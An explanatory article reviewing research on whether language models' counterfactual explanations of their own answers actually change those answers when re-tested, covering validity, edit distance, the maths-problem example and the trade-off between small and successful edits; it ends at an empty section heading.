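# Do language models' counterfactual explanations of their own answers hold up when tested?

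## What a counterfactual self-explanation is and how it is tested

In a counterfactual self-explanation, a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, rewrites an input so that its own answer should change. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) gave seven models their own rewritten inputs and found that many of these inputs did not produce the intended answer. On grade-school maths problems, most of the models reached it less than one time in ten.

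### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation of a decision states which facts led to it and how those facts would have had to differ, with everything else unchanged, for the decision to come out another way. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using such statements to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In its example, a loan applicant learns that the lender refused because their income was £30,000 and would have agreed if it had been £45,000.

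A counterfactual is more useful when it stays close to the actual case. An income of £4 million would presumably have secured the loan too, but hearing so would not help the applicant much. The idea of closeness comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1973 analysed "if A had been so, B would have been so" as a claim about the possible worlds closest to ours in which A holds. Wachter and colleagues accordingly look for the smallest change that yields the other outcome. They add that several nearby alternatives may help more than the single nearest one, which may depend on something the applicant cannot change.

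Counterfactual explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change before they apply again. People can do all of this without following the system's internal logic, which in a modern model may involve millions of interacting variables. A counterfactual describes only how the decision depends on facts outside the system.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give a medical example in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. A model rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 mmHg as at high risk of heart disease, and a clinician asks what would need to be different for a low-risk rating. The model replies that it would have predicted low risk at 110 mmHg. If the reply is true, the clinician has learned that blood pressure matters to this model's rating and can judge whether the model weighs it sensibly. If it is false,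 the clinician may plan a treatment around a threshold that does not exist. The reply is a claim about how the model would rate the patient at 110 mmHg, not about whether he would actually be safer.

### Edits found by search and edits the model writes

Traditionally, a search algorithm finds the counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues treat the search as an optimisation problem. Write $f$ for the trained model, $x$ for the original input, $t$ for the wanted output and $d$ for a measure of distance between inputs. For a given weight $\lambda$, the algorithm looks for the candidate input $c$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

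$$d(x, c) + \lambda\,\bigl[f(c) - t\bigr]^2$$

The squared term grows as the model's output on the candidate gets further from the wanted output $t$, and the distance term grows as the candidate gets further from the original. The algorithm raises the weight $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to $t$. Words can't be changed in small increments, so according to Mayne and colleagues, the usual method for text is to swap keywords (for example, "terrible" for "great" in a film review) and run the model on each variant to see whether its answer changes.

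A search like this runs the model on the edited input, so when it succeeds, the edit it returns is already known to change the model's answer. The drawbacks are that the search can take a lot of computation, many of these methods need access to the model's internals, and some of the results are odd. On images, much the same mathematics produces changes that flip the classification but are too slight for a person to notice.

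In a self-generated counterfactual explanation, the model that made the decision also writes the edit. Researchers had already studied such edits, but *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) was the first paper to successfully apply a self-consistency check to them, which gives the edited input back to the model to see whether its answer changes as requested. In one example, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 rejects a candidate for a senior software job. When told to change the résumé by five words or fewer so that its answer would be yes, the model replaces a bachelor's degree in biology with one in computer science. Given the new résumé in a separate session, it answers yes.

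There is some reason to hope that this works in general. The same weights, the trained numbers that determine a model's behaviour, produce both the decision and the edit, so in principle the model could draw on or simulate its own decision-making while it writes the edit. Madsen and colleagues contrast this with earlier systems in which a separate explanation model, often trained on human-written explanations, had almost no connection to the classifier it was supposed to explain. But when the user reads a self-written edit, it is still an untested prediction about the model and can be wrong.

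### The three steps of the test

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues call such an edit a self-generated counterfactual explanation, or SCE, and test it as follows.

1. The model answers the original input $x$. Its answer is $\hat{y} = f(x)$, where $f$ stands for the model.
2. The researchers choose a target answer $y_{CE}$ that differs from $\hat{y}$ and ask the model to revise the input so that its answer becomes $y_{CE}$. The model writes the revised input, $x_{CE}$.
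3. The model answers $x_{CE}$. The explanation holds if $f(x_{CE}) = y_{CE}$.

Where a task has a fixed set of labels, they draw the target at random from the labels the model did not give. For maths problems, they add a random whole number from 1 to 10 to the model's answer. The target therefore depends on the model's answer, not the correct one. Suppose a model misread a favourable film review as negative, and the researchers used the true label and asked for an edit that makes the review negative. The model could return the review unchanged and pass. Madsen and colleagues avoid this problem by discarding every input the model got wrong.

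Researchers also ask for the edit in different ways. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues use a plain request and a two-stage request, in which the model first picks out the parts of the input that led to its answer and then changes only those.

In the last step, the model can answer with the earlier exchange still visible or in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation that contains the edited input but neither the original answer nor the request for an edit. The fresh context is the proper test because a language model's answer depends on the whole conversation so far. If that conversation includes an instruction to make the answer 25, the model can reply "25" without solving anything. Madsen and colleagues require a new session for this reason, and so do Mayne and colleagues. The model also gave its original answer without this history, so only a fresh context changes the input and nothing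 else. When Dehghanighobadi and colleagues ran the step both ways, keeping the earlier exchange visible raised the success rate sharply on maths problems and lowered it for some other combinations of model and task.

Tests can also vary what is in the model's context while it writes the edit. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compares edits written in the same dialogue as the original answer with edits written from a prompt that only names the target label. In both conditions, the model then classifies the edited text.

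### Scoring the result

Validity is the share of SCEs on which the model, asked again, gives the target answer. For $N$ SCEs,

$$\text{Validity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_{CE,i}) = y_{CE,i}\right]$$

where the bracketed term counts as 1 if the equation inside it is true and as 0 if not. Kalyvas and colleagues instead use the flip rate, which counts any change of answer:

$$\text{Flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_{CE,i}) \neq f(x_i)\right]$$

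The target always differs from the original answer, so every valid SCE is also a flip, and validity can never exceed the flip rate. When only two answers are possible, as in sorting film reviews into positive and negative, the two scores are equal. They can differ with three labels, and by much more when the answer can be any whole number, because any changed answer counts as a flip but only the target answer makes the SCE valid. On a maths task, the flip rate would therefore make a model look much better than validity would on the same edits.

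Both scores exclude cases in which the model writes no usable edit. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues filter out replies that consist of a stray punctuation mark or are much shorter than the original input, and separately report how often each model produced an SCE. A model can therefore score well on validity even if it explained only a small share of its answers.

The size of an edit needs its own measure. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Longer texts leave room for more edits, so researchers divide by the length of the longer text, written here with vertical bars:

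$$\text{Normalised edit distance} = 100 \times \frac{\text{editdistance}(x, x_{CE})}{\max(|x|, |x_{CE}|)}$$

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues report the result as a percentage, for valid SCEs only. Kalyvas and colleagues subtract the same fraction from one to get a "closeness" score, so a distance of 5% is a closeness of 0.95. Both scores more or less measure differences in spelling. Inserting "not" barely changes them but can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so Kalyvas and colleagues also use a separate program to score how similar the two texts are in meaning. A low edit distance also doesn't establish minimality, which depends on whether an even smaller edit would have changed the answer.

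### The care-package problem

The February 2025 version of the paper by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues opens with an example in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is given a problem from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school maths questions. Ken puts a box on a scale and pours in jelly beans until it weighs 2 pounds. He adds enough brownies to triple the weight, then another 2 pounds of jelly beans, then enough gummy worms to double the weight again. How heavy is the box? The model correctly answers 16.

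The researchers then ask it to revise the problem so that its answer becomes 25. The model changes only the starting weight, from 2 pounds to 3. When given the revised problem as a new question, it answers 26.

If the starting weight is $w$ pounds, the final weight is $2(3w + 2)$, or $6w + 4$. Setting $6w + 4 = 25$ gives $w = 3.5$, so changing the starting weight could have produced a final weight of 25 pounds, but the model changed it by the wrong amount.

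| Starting weight (lb) | After brownies | After more jelly beans | After gummy worms | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (original) | 6 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 (the model's edit) | 9 | 11 | 22 | 26 |
| 3.5 (an edit that reaches the target) | 10.5 | 12.5 | 25 | not asked |

The target of 25 was awkward because the last step doubles the weight. If that step stays and every weight is a whole number of pounds, the answer must be even. The model therefore needed to use a fraction or change the structure of the problem, for example by adding a closing sentence in which Ken adds nine more pounds.

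The model's answer changed from 16 to 26, so this SCE counts as a flip, but it is not valid because the target was 25. The edit was also arithmetically wrong, since the correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but neither score measures this. An SCE's validity does not depend on whether the edit's arithmetic is correct. If the model had answered 25 to its revised problem, the SCE would have been valid despite the faulty arithmetic, because it would have correctly described what the model does. If the model had written 3.5 and then miscalculated the answer, the edit would have been arithmetically correct but the explanation would have been false. Miscalculation is a real possibility here, since the researchers had the models give only a final answer on these problems, without working.

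The attempt is not valid, so it would not count toward the reported average, even though its edit distance looks excellent at one character in a text of about 440, or roughly 0.2%.

### What failing and passing establish

An SCE is a claim that the model would give a particular answer to a particular input. To test it, researchers give the model that input in a fresh context. If the model gives a different answer, the SCE is a false description of its behaviour, and researchers can establish this without knowing anything about the model's inner workings.

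The model may have misunderstood the request, since "Revise the problem so your final answer becomes 25" is easy to read as "write a problem whose correct answer is 25". On that reading, the test measures skill at writing maths problems as much as it measures self-description. I would not dismiss this objection for maths tasks, but it does not explain the care-package edit, which fails on both readings.

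Madsen and colleagues concede that nobody can fully verify how a model interprets a prompt, but argue that the user's intent matters most for deployed systems. They also warn against reading too much into a failed test, since another wording or another sample from the same model might have produced an edit that worked. A failure therefore refutes only the explanation the model gave, not every explanation it could have given. This distinction is of little help to a clinician who asks once and acts on the reply.

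A pass is harder to interpret. Madsen and colleagues and Kalyvas and colleagues both call an SCE that passes "faithful". Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object to that use of the word. On the definition they adopt, a faithful explanation accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the answer, but tests that alter an input and compare outputs do not examine that process. Such tests measure self-consistency, which Parcalabescu and Frank regard as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model might produce its answers and explanations through different internal processes, perhaps without even using the same parameters, and the answers and explanations could still agree.

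With a film review, a model could pass the test without using any information about itself. Almost any reader could predict that changing "terrible" to "great" will turn a negative verdict into a positive one, and a model that has learned how people write and judge reviews can make the same prediction. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that if a model imitates human behaviour well enough both when it classifies and when it edits, its explanations will be consistent whether or not it can model itself. Although Kalyvas and colleagues use the word "faithful", they likewise treat SCEs as evidence about behaviour and not as direct access to internal reasoning.

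A valid SCE is only partial evidence even about behaviour, because it identifies one change that alters the answer and leaves out all the others. Wachter and colleagues make this point about discrimination. A counterfactual that changes a person's race can be evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. In the hiring example, the edited résumé shows that swapping the degree was enough to turn a no into a yes, but it can't show whether the candidate's sex also mattered.

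## How often the edit produces the answer the model said it would

The edits that Dehghanighobadi and colleagues collected produced the answer the model said they would about 70% of the time outside mathematics and 5% of the time on maths problems, averaged over models and tasks. The researchers tested seven open-weight models (models whose trained weights anyone can download) with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran both the plain and the two-stage request at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word, and at 0.5, where it sometimes picks another.

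All of Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' figures below come from the February 2025 version of their paper. They presented a revised version, with a different opening example and further analyses, in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. The overall conclusion in its abstract is the same.

### Seven models on six tasks

Two of the six datasets concern judgements about people. DiscrimEval has 70 scenarios, such as whether to grant someone a loan or a medical treatment, and "yes" is always the answer the person would want. The original dataset varies the person's gender, race and age, but here the person is always a 20-year-old white woman. FolkTexts contains descriptions of people drawn from 2018 US census data, and the model predicts whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year.

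The other datasets are more familiar language and maths exercises. SST2 contains single sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Another dataset contains finance tweets labelled bearish, bullish or neutral. In MGNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The care-package problem comes from GSM8K. The researchers took 250 random inputs from each class, or 250 in total for GSM8K, except for DiscrimEval, which is too small for that.

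The table gives validity in a fresh context, in per cent, for the plain request at temperature 0.

| Model | SST2 | DiscrimEval | Finance tweets | MGNLI | FolkTexts | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 33 | 65 | 61 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94 | 90 | 88 | 87 | 67 | 13 |
| Mistral-7B | 84 | 86 | 82 | 58 | 68 | 6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 98 | 84 | 82 | 84 | 53 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 37 | 86 | 91 | 0 | 2 |
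| Gemma-2-27B | 99 | 84 | 75 | 23 | 100 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92 | 84 | 77 | 72 | 34 | 3 |

Some of these numbers are unreliable. Gemma-2-9B wrote a usable edit for only 16% of the DiscrimEval scenarios (about 11) and 0.2% of the FolkTexts inputs (one of 500). Gemma-2-27B's score on MGNLI rises from 23% to 73% at temperature 0.5. A moderate change in randomness should not triple a score that reflects something stable about the model, so the broad pattern across tasks is safer to rely on than any single score.

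The film-review scores are the highest for most models but probably the least informative, because a model can pass using general knowledge of reviews. The researchers asked for a change in the review's sentiment, not in the model's answer. They also set no limit on the size of the change, since they included an instruction to keep changes small only in the two-stage request. Gemma-2-27B scored 99% on SST2, but its valid edits had a normalised edit distance of 72%, which means it had more or less written new reviews.

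FolkTexts is a harder test of the same ability. Llama-3.3-70B's valid edits there had an edit distance of only 9%, so the model was changing a few details about a person and predicting that its income estimate would cross the $50,000 line. It was wrong one time in three. Knowing that more education or a better-paid job raises income is enough to choose the direction of an edit, but the model also has to judge how large the edit must be to change its own answer.

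### Why the maths scores are so low

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues treat the GSM8K result as their most striking evidence that models cannot explain themselves counterfactually. Weak arithmetic could also explain the result, because the models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, which many language models of that generation needed to do to solve problems like these reliably.

An SCE on GSM8K usually succeeds only if two separate things go right. The model has to write a problem whose correct answer is the target, and then it has to solve that problem in a fresh context. Let $a$ be the probability that the edited problem is right and $b$ the probability that the model then solves it. If one ignores the cases in which two mistakes happen to cancel out,

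$$\text{Validity} \approx a \times b$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets each of the two steps right 36% of the time. Its validity would be about 13%, which matches the best score in the table. Being mediocre at arithmetic without written working would be enough to explain that score, so there would be no need to assume that the model has a particular lack of self-knowledge.

The explanations are false whatever the cause, but the cause affects what can be concluded about the model, since a model that cannot do the arithmetic will also fail to predict the result of its own arithmetic. Letting the models show their working at both steps would help to separate the two possible causes. The one reasoning model in the study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, scored only 3%, but it was also told to give just the answer, so its score does not show which cause is responsible.

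### Re-testing in the same conversation

The same edits got very different scores when the researchers left the earlier exchange visible during the re-test. The table compares two of the models, again in per cent and with the plain request at temperature 0.

| Task | Llama-3.3-70B, fresh | Llama-3.3-70B, visible | Mistral-Small-24B, fresh | Mistral-Small-24B, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 94 | 86 | 98 | 99 |
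| DiscrimEval | 90 | 77 | 84 | 90 |
| Finance tweets | 88 | 71 | 82 | 100 |
| MGNLI | 87 | 69 | 84 | 98 |
| FolkTexts | 67 | 99 | 53 | 99 |
| GSM8K | 13 | 61 | 0 | 86 |

On GSM8K, validity rose for all seven models with the request in context. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues conclude that information that should be irrelevant affects the models' mathematical reasoning, which they consider a flaw. But the models may simply have copied the target from the conversation. Mistral-Small's scores fit this explanation well. In a fresh context, none of its edited problems led it to the target. With the request in context, it gave the target for 86% of the same problems, so the 86% doesn't measure the quality of the edits.

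Copying cannot explain the scores that fell. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 90% to 77% on DiscrimEval, a difference of roughly nine of the 70 scenarios, and its scores also fell on three other tasks. The smaller Llama's scores fell on the same four tasks and rose on the same two. The visible conversation contains the model's original answer as well as the target, so one guess is that the model is inclined to stick to its original answer, but the experiment does not test this.

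The most natural way for a chatbot user to check an explanation is to paste the edited input back into the same chat, but this can make a bad explanation look good or vice versa.

### Changing the request

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found no consistent benefit from the two-stage request, which makes models name the important parts of the input first and so might help if they miss by editing the wrong parts. The models produced usable edits about as often as without it, and validity rose for some combinations of model and task and fell for others.

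With the two-stage request at temperature 0, Mistral-Small's validity on GSM8K is listed as 74% in a fresh context and 1% with the exchange visible. These two figures were probably swapped, so the apparent success in a fresh context should be set aside. At temperature 0.5 the figures are 1% and 67%, and every other GSM8K result for this model is also lower in the fresh context.

Kalyvas and colleagues show more clearly what the two-stage request does. They tested ten models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families on full film reviews and on e-SNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Human annotators had already marked the words that justify the correct label in both datasets, so the researchers could measure what share of a model's changes fell on those words.

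Of the three requests they compared, the two-stage one gave the highest share in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task, and also the edits closest to the original text in 15 of 20. Qwen-2.5-32B on film reviews is a good example:

- the share of its changes that fell on human-marked words rose from 43% to 60%;
- its closeness score rose from 0.74 to 0.90;
- its flip rate fell from 92% to 82%.

The second set of edits misdescribes the model more often, though readers would probably prefer it because it is tidier and concentrates on the words a person would have picked. Kalyvas and colleagues suggest that such edits reflect the structure the prompt imposes more than whatever drives the model's decision.

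The paper's claim that the two-stage request lowers the flip rate is slightly overstated. The two-stage request produced a higher flip rate than the plain request in 11 of the 20 combinations, and its average across all 20 was about one percentage point higher. It did consistently worse only among the Qwen models with 14 billion parameters or more, where it lowered the flip rate on both tasks. The abstract is more accurate in saying that the method "does not consistently improve faithfulness".

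When the model wrote its edit in the same dialogue as its original answer (which is separate from leaving the dialogue visible during the re-test), the flip rate was the highest of the three requests in 12 of the 20 combinations, but the average gain over the plain request was under four points. The plain request states only that a text "was classified as" negative and asks for a version that "the classifier" would call positive, without mentioning that the classifier is the model itself. If models had useful knowledge of their own decisions, one might expect them to do much better once they could see that the decision was theirs. The small gain fits better with models relying on a general idea of what makes a review positive, although a model might recognise its own sort of judgement without being told.

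### Larger models

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' table does not support their claim that the smaller models tend to produce valid SCEs more often than the larger ones. The larger Llama has a higher rate than the smaller one on all six tasks. The larger Mistral's rate is higher on two tasks, lower on three and tied on one. The larger Gemma's is higher on four and lower on two, but on three of those four tasks the smaller Gemma produced hardly any edits. They also describe MGNLI as an exception where the larger Gemma does better, but the table shows 23% for the larger Gemma and 91% for the smaller one.

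Kalyvas and colleagues set out to measure the effect of size and found a strong one. Across all their combinations of model, task and request, the rank correlation between size and flip rate was 0.87, where 1 would mean that a larger model always had a higher flip rate. Each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points. These are their flip rates for the plain request, in per cent:

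| Model | Film reviews | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3 | 22 |
| Llama 3B | 44 | 21 |
| Llama 8B | 80 | 65 |
| Llama 70B | 82 | 87 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17 | 53 |
| Qwen 3B | 22 | 55 |
| Qwen 7B | 65 | 80 |
| Qwen 14B | 81 | 84 |
| Qwen 32B | 92 | 95 |
| Qwen 72B | 94 | 94 |

The gain of 12 points per doubling is an average, and most of the improvement comes below about 10 billion parameters. Going from 8 to 70 billion is a little over three doublings, which would add more than 35 points at the average rate, but Llama gained 2 points on film reviews and 22 on e-SNLI. Qwen's results barely changed between 32 and 72 billion. This flattening may partly explain why the seven models in the earlier study, all with at least 7 billion parameters, show no clear relation between size and validity.

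The correlation also doesn't show why larger models do better. Kalyvas and colleagues argue that it takes capacity for a model to identify the evidence behind its decision and change it enough to reverse that decision. But larger models also follow instructions better and write more fluently, and a model with 1 billion parameters that changes its answer on 3% of its edits may be failing at something much more basic than self-description. The share of changes that fell on human-marked words did rise with size, but only to between 50% and 59% for the largest models, averaged over the three requests.

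The same model can also score very differently in the two studies. Llama-3.1-8B reached 42% on film reviews in one and 80% in the other. The first study used single-sentence reviews and the second used full texts, but their prompts also differed, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered. A validity score therefore applies only to the model on the particular task and with the prompt wording tested.

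Neither study includes a frontier model from 2026, and some of their results are more likely than others to apply to newer models. The GSM8K scores are the least likely to hold, because current models solve grade-school arithmetic easily. Film-review scores had little room to improve even in 2025. A new test on FolkTexts would be the most informative, since being good at maths does not enable a model to predict the point at which its own estimate of someone's income passes $50,000.

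### Checking each edit before using it

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) drew a more favourable conclusion from similar failures. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, they tested three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on two classification tasks. They found that asking for counterfactuals can produce faithful, informative and easily verified results if the prompts suit the task and someone checks the results for validity.

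The group later extended the work to three tasks and to models of up to 70 billion parameters. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, report that the edits do not always change the model's answer, which agrees with the other studies. They think this can be solved by having the model write several candidate edits at high temperature, running the model on each, and keeping one that works. At temperature 0, a model would tend to write the same edit every time. They also give a formula for estimating how many tries it will take to get a valid explanation.

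A rough version of that calculation shows when the method is practical. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Llama-3.3-70B produces a valid edit 67% of the time on FolkTexts, so three independent tries would give a 96% chance of at least one. On GSM8K, where it succeeds 13% of the time, a 95% chance would take 22 tries. These estimates are optimistic because real tries are not independent, and a model that fails on an input once may well fail on it again. Even so, the method can be reasonably fast. In experiments by Randl and colleagues, it was on average 16 times faster than SHAP, a standard technique that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the answer, usually by running the model on many altered versions of the input.

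Checking the edits a model proposes is a good solution for a user who wants a true statement about what would change the model's answer, and it should work wherever the model succeeds at least occasionally. But it gives up what made self-explanation attractive, the idea that a model could report on its own decisions without anyone running a search. The model only proposes candidates, and the check determines which are true, so a different model could propose them instead and any edit that passed would be just as valid.

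## The trade-off between small edits and edits that work

An edit that passes the check is a true statement about the model but can be nearly useless. Suppose a model judges whether houses are worth more or less than $1.5 million, and it puts one enormous house above that price and one tiny house below it. It could explain all its answers with those two houses, offering the enormous one when the target is "above" and the tiny one when it is "below". Its validity would be 100%, even though none of its explanations would depend on the house in question.

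A stricter test therefore has to check whether an edit is the smallest one that changes the model's answer. With ordinary text, that would mean trying every smaller rewrite, so Mayne and colleagues used inputs with so few possible values that they could try them all.

### Mapping the whole decision boundary

They built three small tables, simplified from real datasets, each with a yes-or-no question:

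- **Income:** does a person of a given age (17 to 96) and education (24 levels) earn more than $50,000 a year?
- **House prices:** does a house cost more than $1.5 million, given its area (500 to 10,000 square feet in steps of 500), bedrooms (1 to 5), bathrooms (1 to 4) and floors (1 to 4)?
- **Heart disease:** does a patient have it, given their age, sex, systolic blood pressure and total cholesterol?

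Each table contains every combination of its values, which makes 1,920 people, 1,600 houses and 1,936 patients. A template turns each row into a short description, and the model answers the question for every row. These answers map the model's whole decision boundary. The researchers then ask the model for an edit to each row. Any edit that keeps to the allowed values produces another row in the table, so they can look up the answer the model already gave for that row in a separate context.

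Each model received two versions of the request in separate conversations, both listing the allowed values. The plain version asks only for revised data that would have changed the model's answer. The minimal version asks for the smallest such change, explains how to calculate distance, and tells the model to land "just the other side of your internal decision boundary".

### Measuring how far an edit overshoots

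Mayne and colleagues measure size with Gower's distance, which averages the change in each feature as a fraction of that feature's range. For two rows $z$ and $z'$ with $p$ features,

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\max_k - \min_k}$$

where $\max_k$ and $\min_k$ are the largest and smallest values of feature $k$ in the table. Education levels count by their rank, and a change of sex counts as 1. The distance is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows at opposite extremes on every feature.

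The minimal counterfactual $z_M$ is the nearest row to which the model gives the target answer $y'$:

$$z_M \in \arg\min_{z'} d(z, z') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(z') = y'$$

Several rows can tie for nearest. The excess distance of a valid SCE $z'$ is how much further it lies from the original than the minimal counterfactual does:

$$\text{Excess distance} = d(z, z') - d(z, z_M)$$

An invented example is a house with 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and one floor, which a model rates as below $1.5 million. Adding 500 square feet gives a distance from the original house of $\tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{500}{9500}$, or about 0.013. Adding a bedroom gives a distance of $\tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{4}$, or about 0.063, and adding a bathroom or a floor gives about 0.083. If the model's answer first changes to "above" at 4,500 square feet, that larger house is the minimal counterfactual,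 because it is only about 0.04 away, closer than any house with a different number of rooms or floors.

| Edited house (invented) | Distance from original | Model's answer | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 sq ft, otherwise unchanged | 0.01 | below | none, because the edit is not valid |
| 4,500 sq ft, otherwise unchanged | 0.04 | above | 0 |
| 5,000 sq ft, otherwise unchanged | 0.05 | above | 0.01 |
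| 10,000 sq ft, 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms, 4 floors | 0.73 | above | 0.69 |

The 4,500-square-foot house is both valid and minimal, so the task allows an edit to be both. The trade-off arises when a model can't predict exactly where the boundary is. Suppose the model edits in a sensible direction, the boundary lies at distance $B$ in that direction, and the edit has length $e$. The edit works if $e \geq B$, and it then overshoots by $e - B$. When $B$ is uncertain, longer edits are more likely to work, but they overshoot by more.

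### Large edits work and small ones fail

With the plain request, five of the seven models had a validity of at least 99% on all three tables. The other two, both DeepSeek models, ranged from 78% to 94%. The table below shows how far the valid edits overshot on average, and how validity changed when the researchers asked for minimal edits.

| Model | Excess distance, plain request: income | Houses | Heart | Validity (%), minimal request: income | Houses | Heart |
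|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 50 | 15 | 32 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 11 | 13 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 10 | 21 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 67 | 18 | 23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 52 | 19 | 19 |
| o3 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 50 | 40 | 32 |

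OpenAI's reasoning model o3 shows the pattern most clearly. With the plain request, all its edits worked, but they overshot by 16%, 42% and 50% of the span of the data. When asked to change a house from "below" to "above", it returned the largest house in the table 46% of the time, much like the imaginary model with two stock answers. On heart disease, 34% of its edits went to one extreme or the other. Income edits were less extreme, perhaps because income does not always rise with age or education, but models still repeated certain answers. To get an income above $50,000, Llama-3.3-70B often returned a person between 30 and 50 with a bachelor's degree.

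With the minimal request, average validity on income fell from 97% to 36%. It was even lower on the other tables, at about 27% on heart disease and 20% on house prices. The edits that worked overshot only slightly, with an average excess distance of 0.07 or less for every model and table. This measure makes the models look better than they were, because it leaves out failed edits, and a tiny edit works only if the original was already close to the boundary.

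Mayne and colleagues also measured the share of all inputs for which a model found a minimal counterfactual. The average was 3% with the plain request and 15% when the request asked for a minimal counterfactual, and no model exceeded 32% on any table.

A model could make some of those hits without any information about the boundary. There are 80 combinations of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, each with 20 possible areas. If the model's answer changes at most once as the area grows, at most two of the 20 houses in each combination are one step from the change. A model that always moved the area one step towards the target would therefore succeed on up to 10% of the houses, and every success would be an exact hit because no smaller edit exists. Llama-3.3-70B's edits worked for 10% of houses and were exact hits for 7%, so it did no better than this rule could. o3 did much better, at 40% and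 24%, which suggests that its edits reflected at least rough information about where its answer would change.

### Checks on simpler explanations

The result might depend on how the researchers measured distance, so they repeated the test on Llama-3.3-70B with three other measures. Two scale each feature by how much it varies, and one compares the meaning of the two descriptions. With each measure, validity still dropped sharply, from 100% for the plain request to 12–13% for the minimal one. The paper describes this as a check on house prices, but the Gower figures it gives for comparison match Llama's income results, so it is unclear which table the check used.

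Rewording the requests made little difference. The researchers had o3 write 20 versions of each request and tried them on Llama-3.3-70B with the house-price table, and no version produced edits that were both valid and minimal. Raising the temperature to 1 didn't remove the trade-off either. The largest change in validity under the minimal request was Gemma-2-27B's drop from 50% to 37% on income.

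An unstable boundary would be a more serious problem. Minimal edits are supposed to land close to the boundary, so if a model's answers there varied with the question's phrasing, a good edit could fail by chance. To test this, the researchers had Llama-3.3-70B answer the income question under 50 rewordings at temperature 1. Its answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the edits that had originally failed also failed under all 50 rewordings. Counting all the other failed edits as successes would raise the model's validity on income only from 15% to about 22.5%.

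The models might also have been unable to work out which of two edits was smaller. In 1,000 trials, Mayne and colleagues gave each model a house and four alternatives and asked which was closest by Gower's distance. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were right 98% to 100% of the time. The other four were right 58% to 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Poor arithmetic may therefore have contributed to those four models' failures, but it can't explain why o3, which got every trial right, failed on most of its minimal edits. Misjudging distances also explains oversized edits better than it explains edits that leave the answer unchanged. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the cause is the models' failure to predict their own answers.

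### Small tables and older models

These tables are much simpler than real records. Mayne and colleagues expect models to do worse with more features, since there are more directions to search for the boundary. Their results are consistent with this, as the models did best on the income table, which has two features while the others have four. But three tables are too few to establish a trend.

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, tables of labelled examples and asked it to label new rows. Its accuracy fell as the number of columns grew, while eight standard machine-learning methods held steady or improved. The model also sometimes stated decision rules that its own predictions did not follow. Learning a rule from examples is a different task from explaining one's own judgement, so these results do not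 show how well the model would write counterfactuals, but they make it unlikely that wider tables would be easier.

Simple tables can also be unfair to the models. A table with every combination of values includes unrealistic cases, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate or a 500-square-foot house with five bedrooms and four floors. The nearest counterfactual may be one of these, and a model might give a more realistic one instead.

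The scores also treat an edit that stops one step short of the boundary the same as one that goes nowhere near it. A model that can locate its boundary well but not exactly could score poorly because it interprets "smallest change" too literally. Low validity when models are asked for minimal edits is therefore good evidence that their explanations are unreliable, but it doesn't measure well how accurately they can locate their own boundaries.

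All seven models are now out of date, and the newest, o3, is from April 2025. The trade-off may not be permanent. In *MACRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute it largely to relying on prompting alone, and they reduced it on text tasks by training the models.

### Whether more capable models do better

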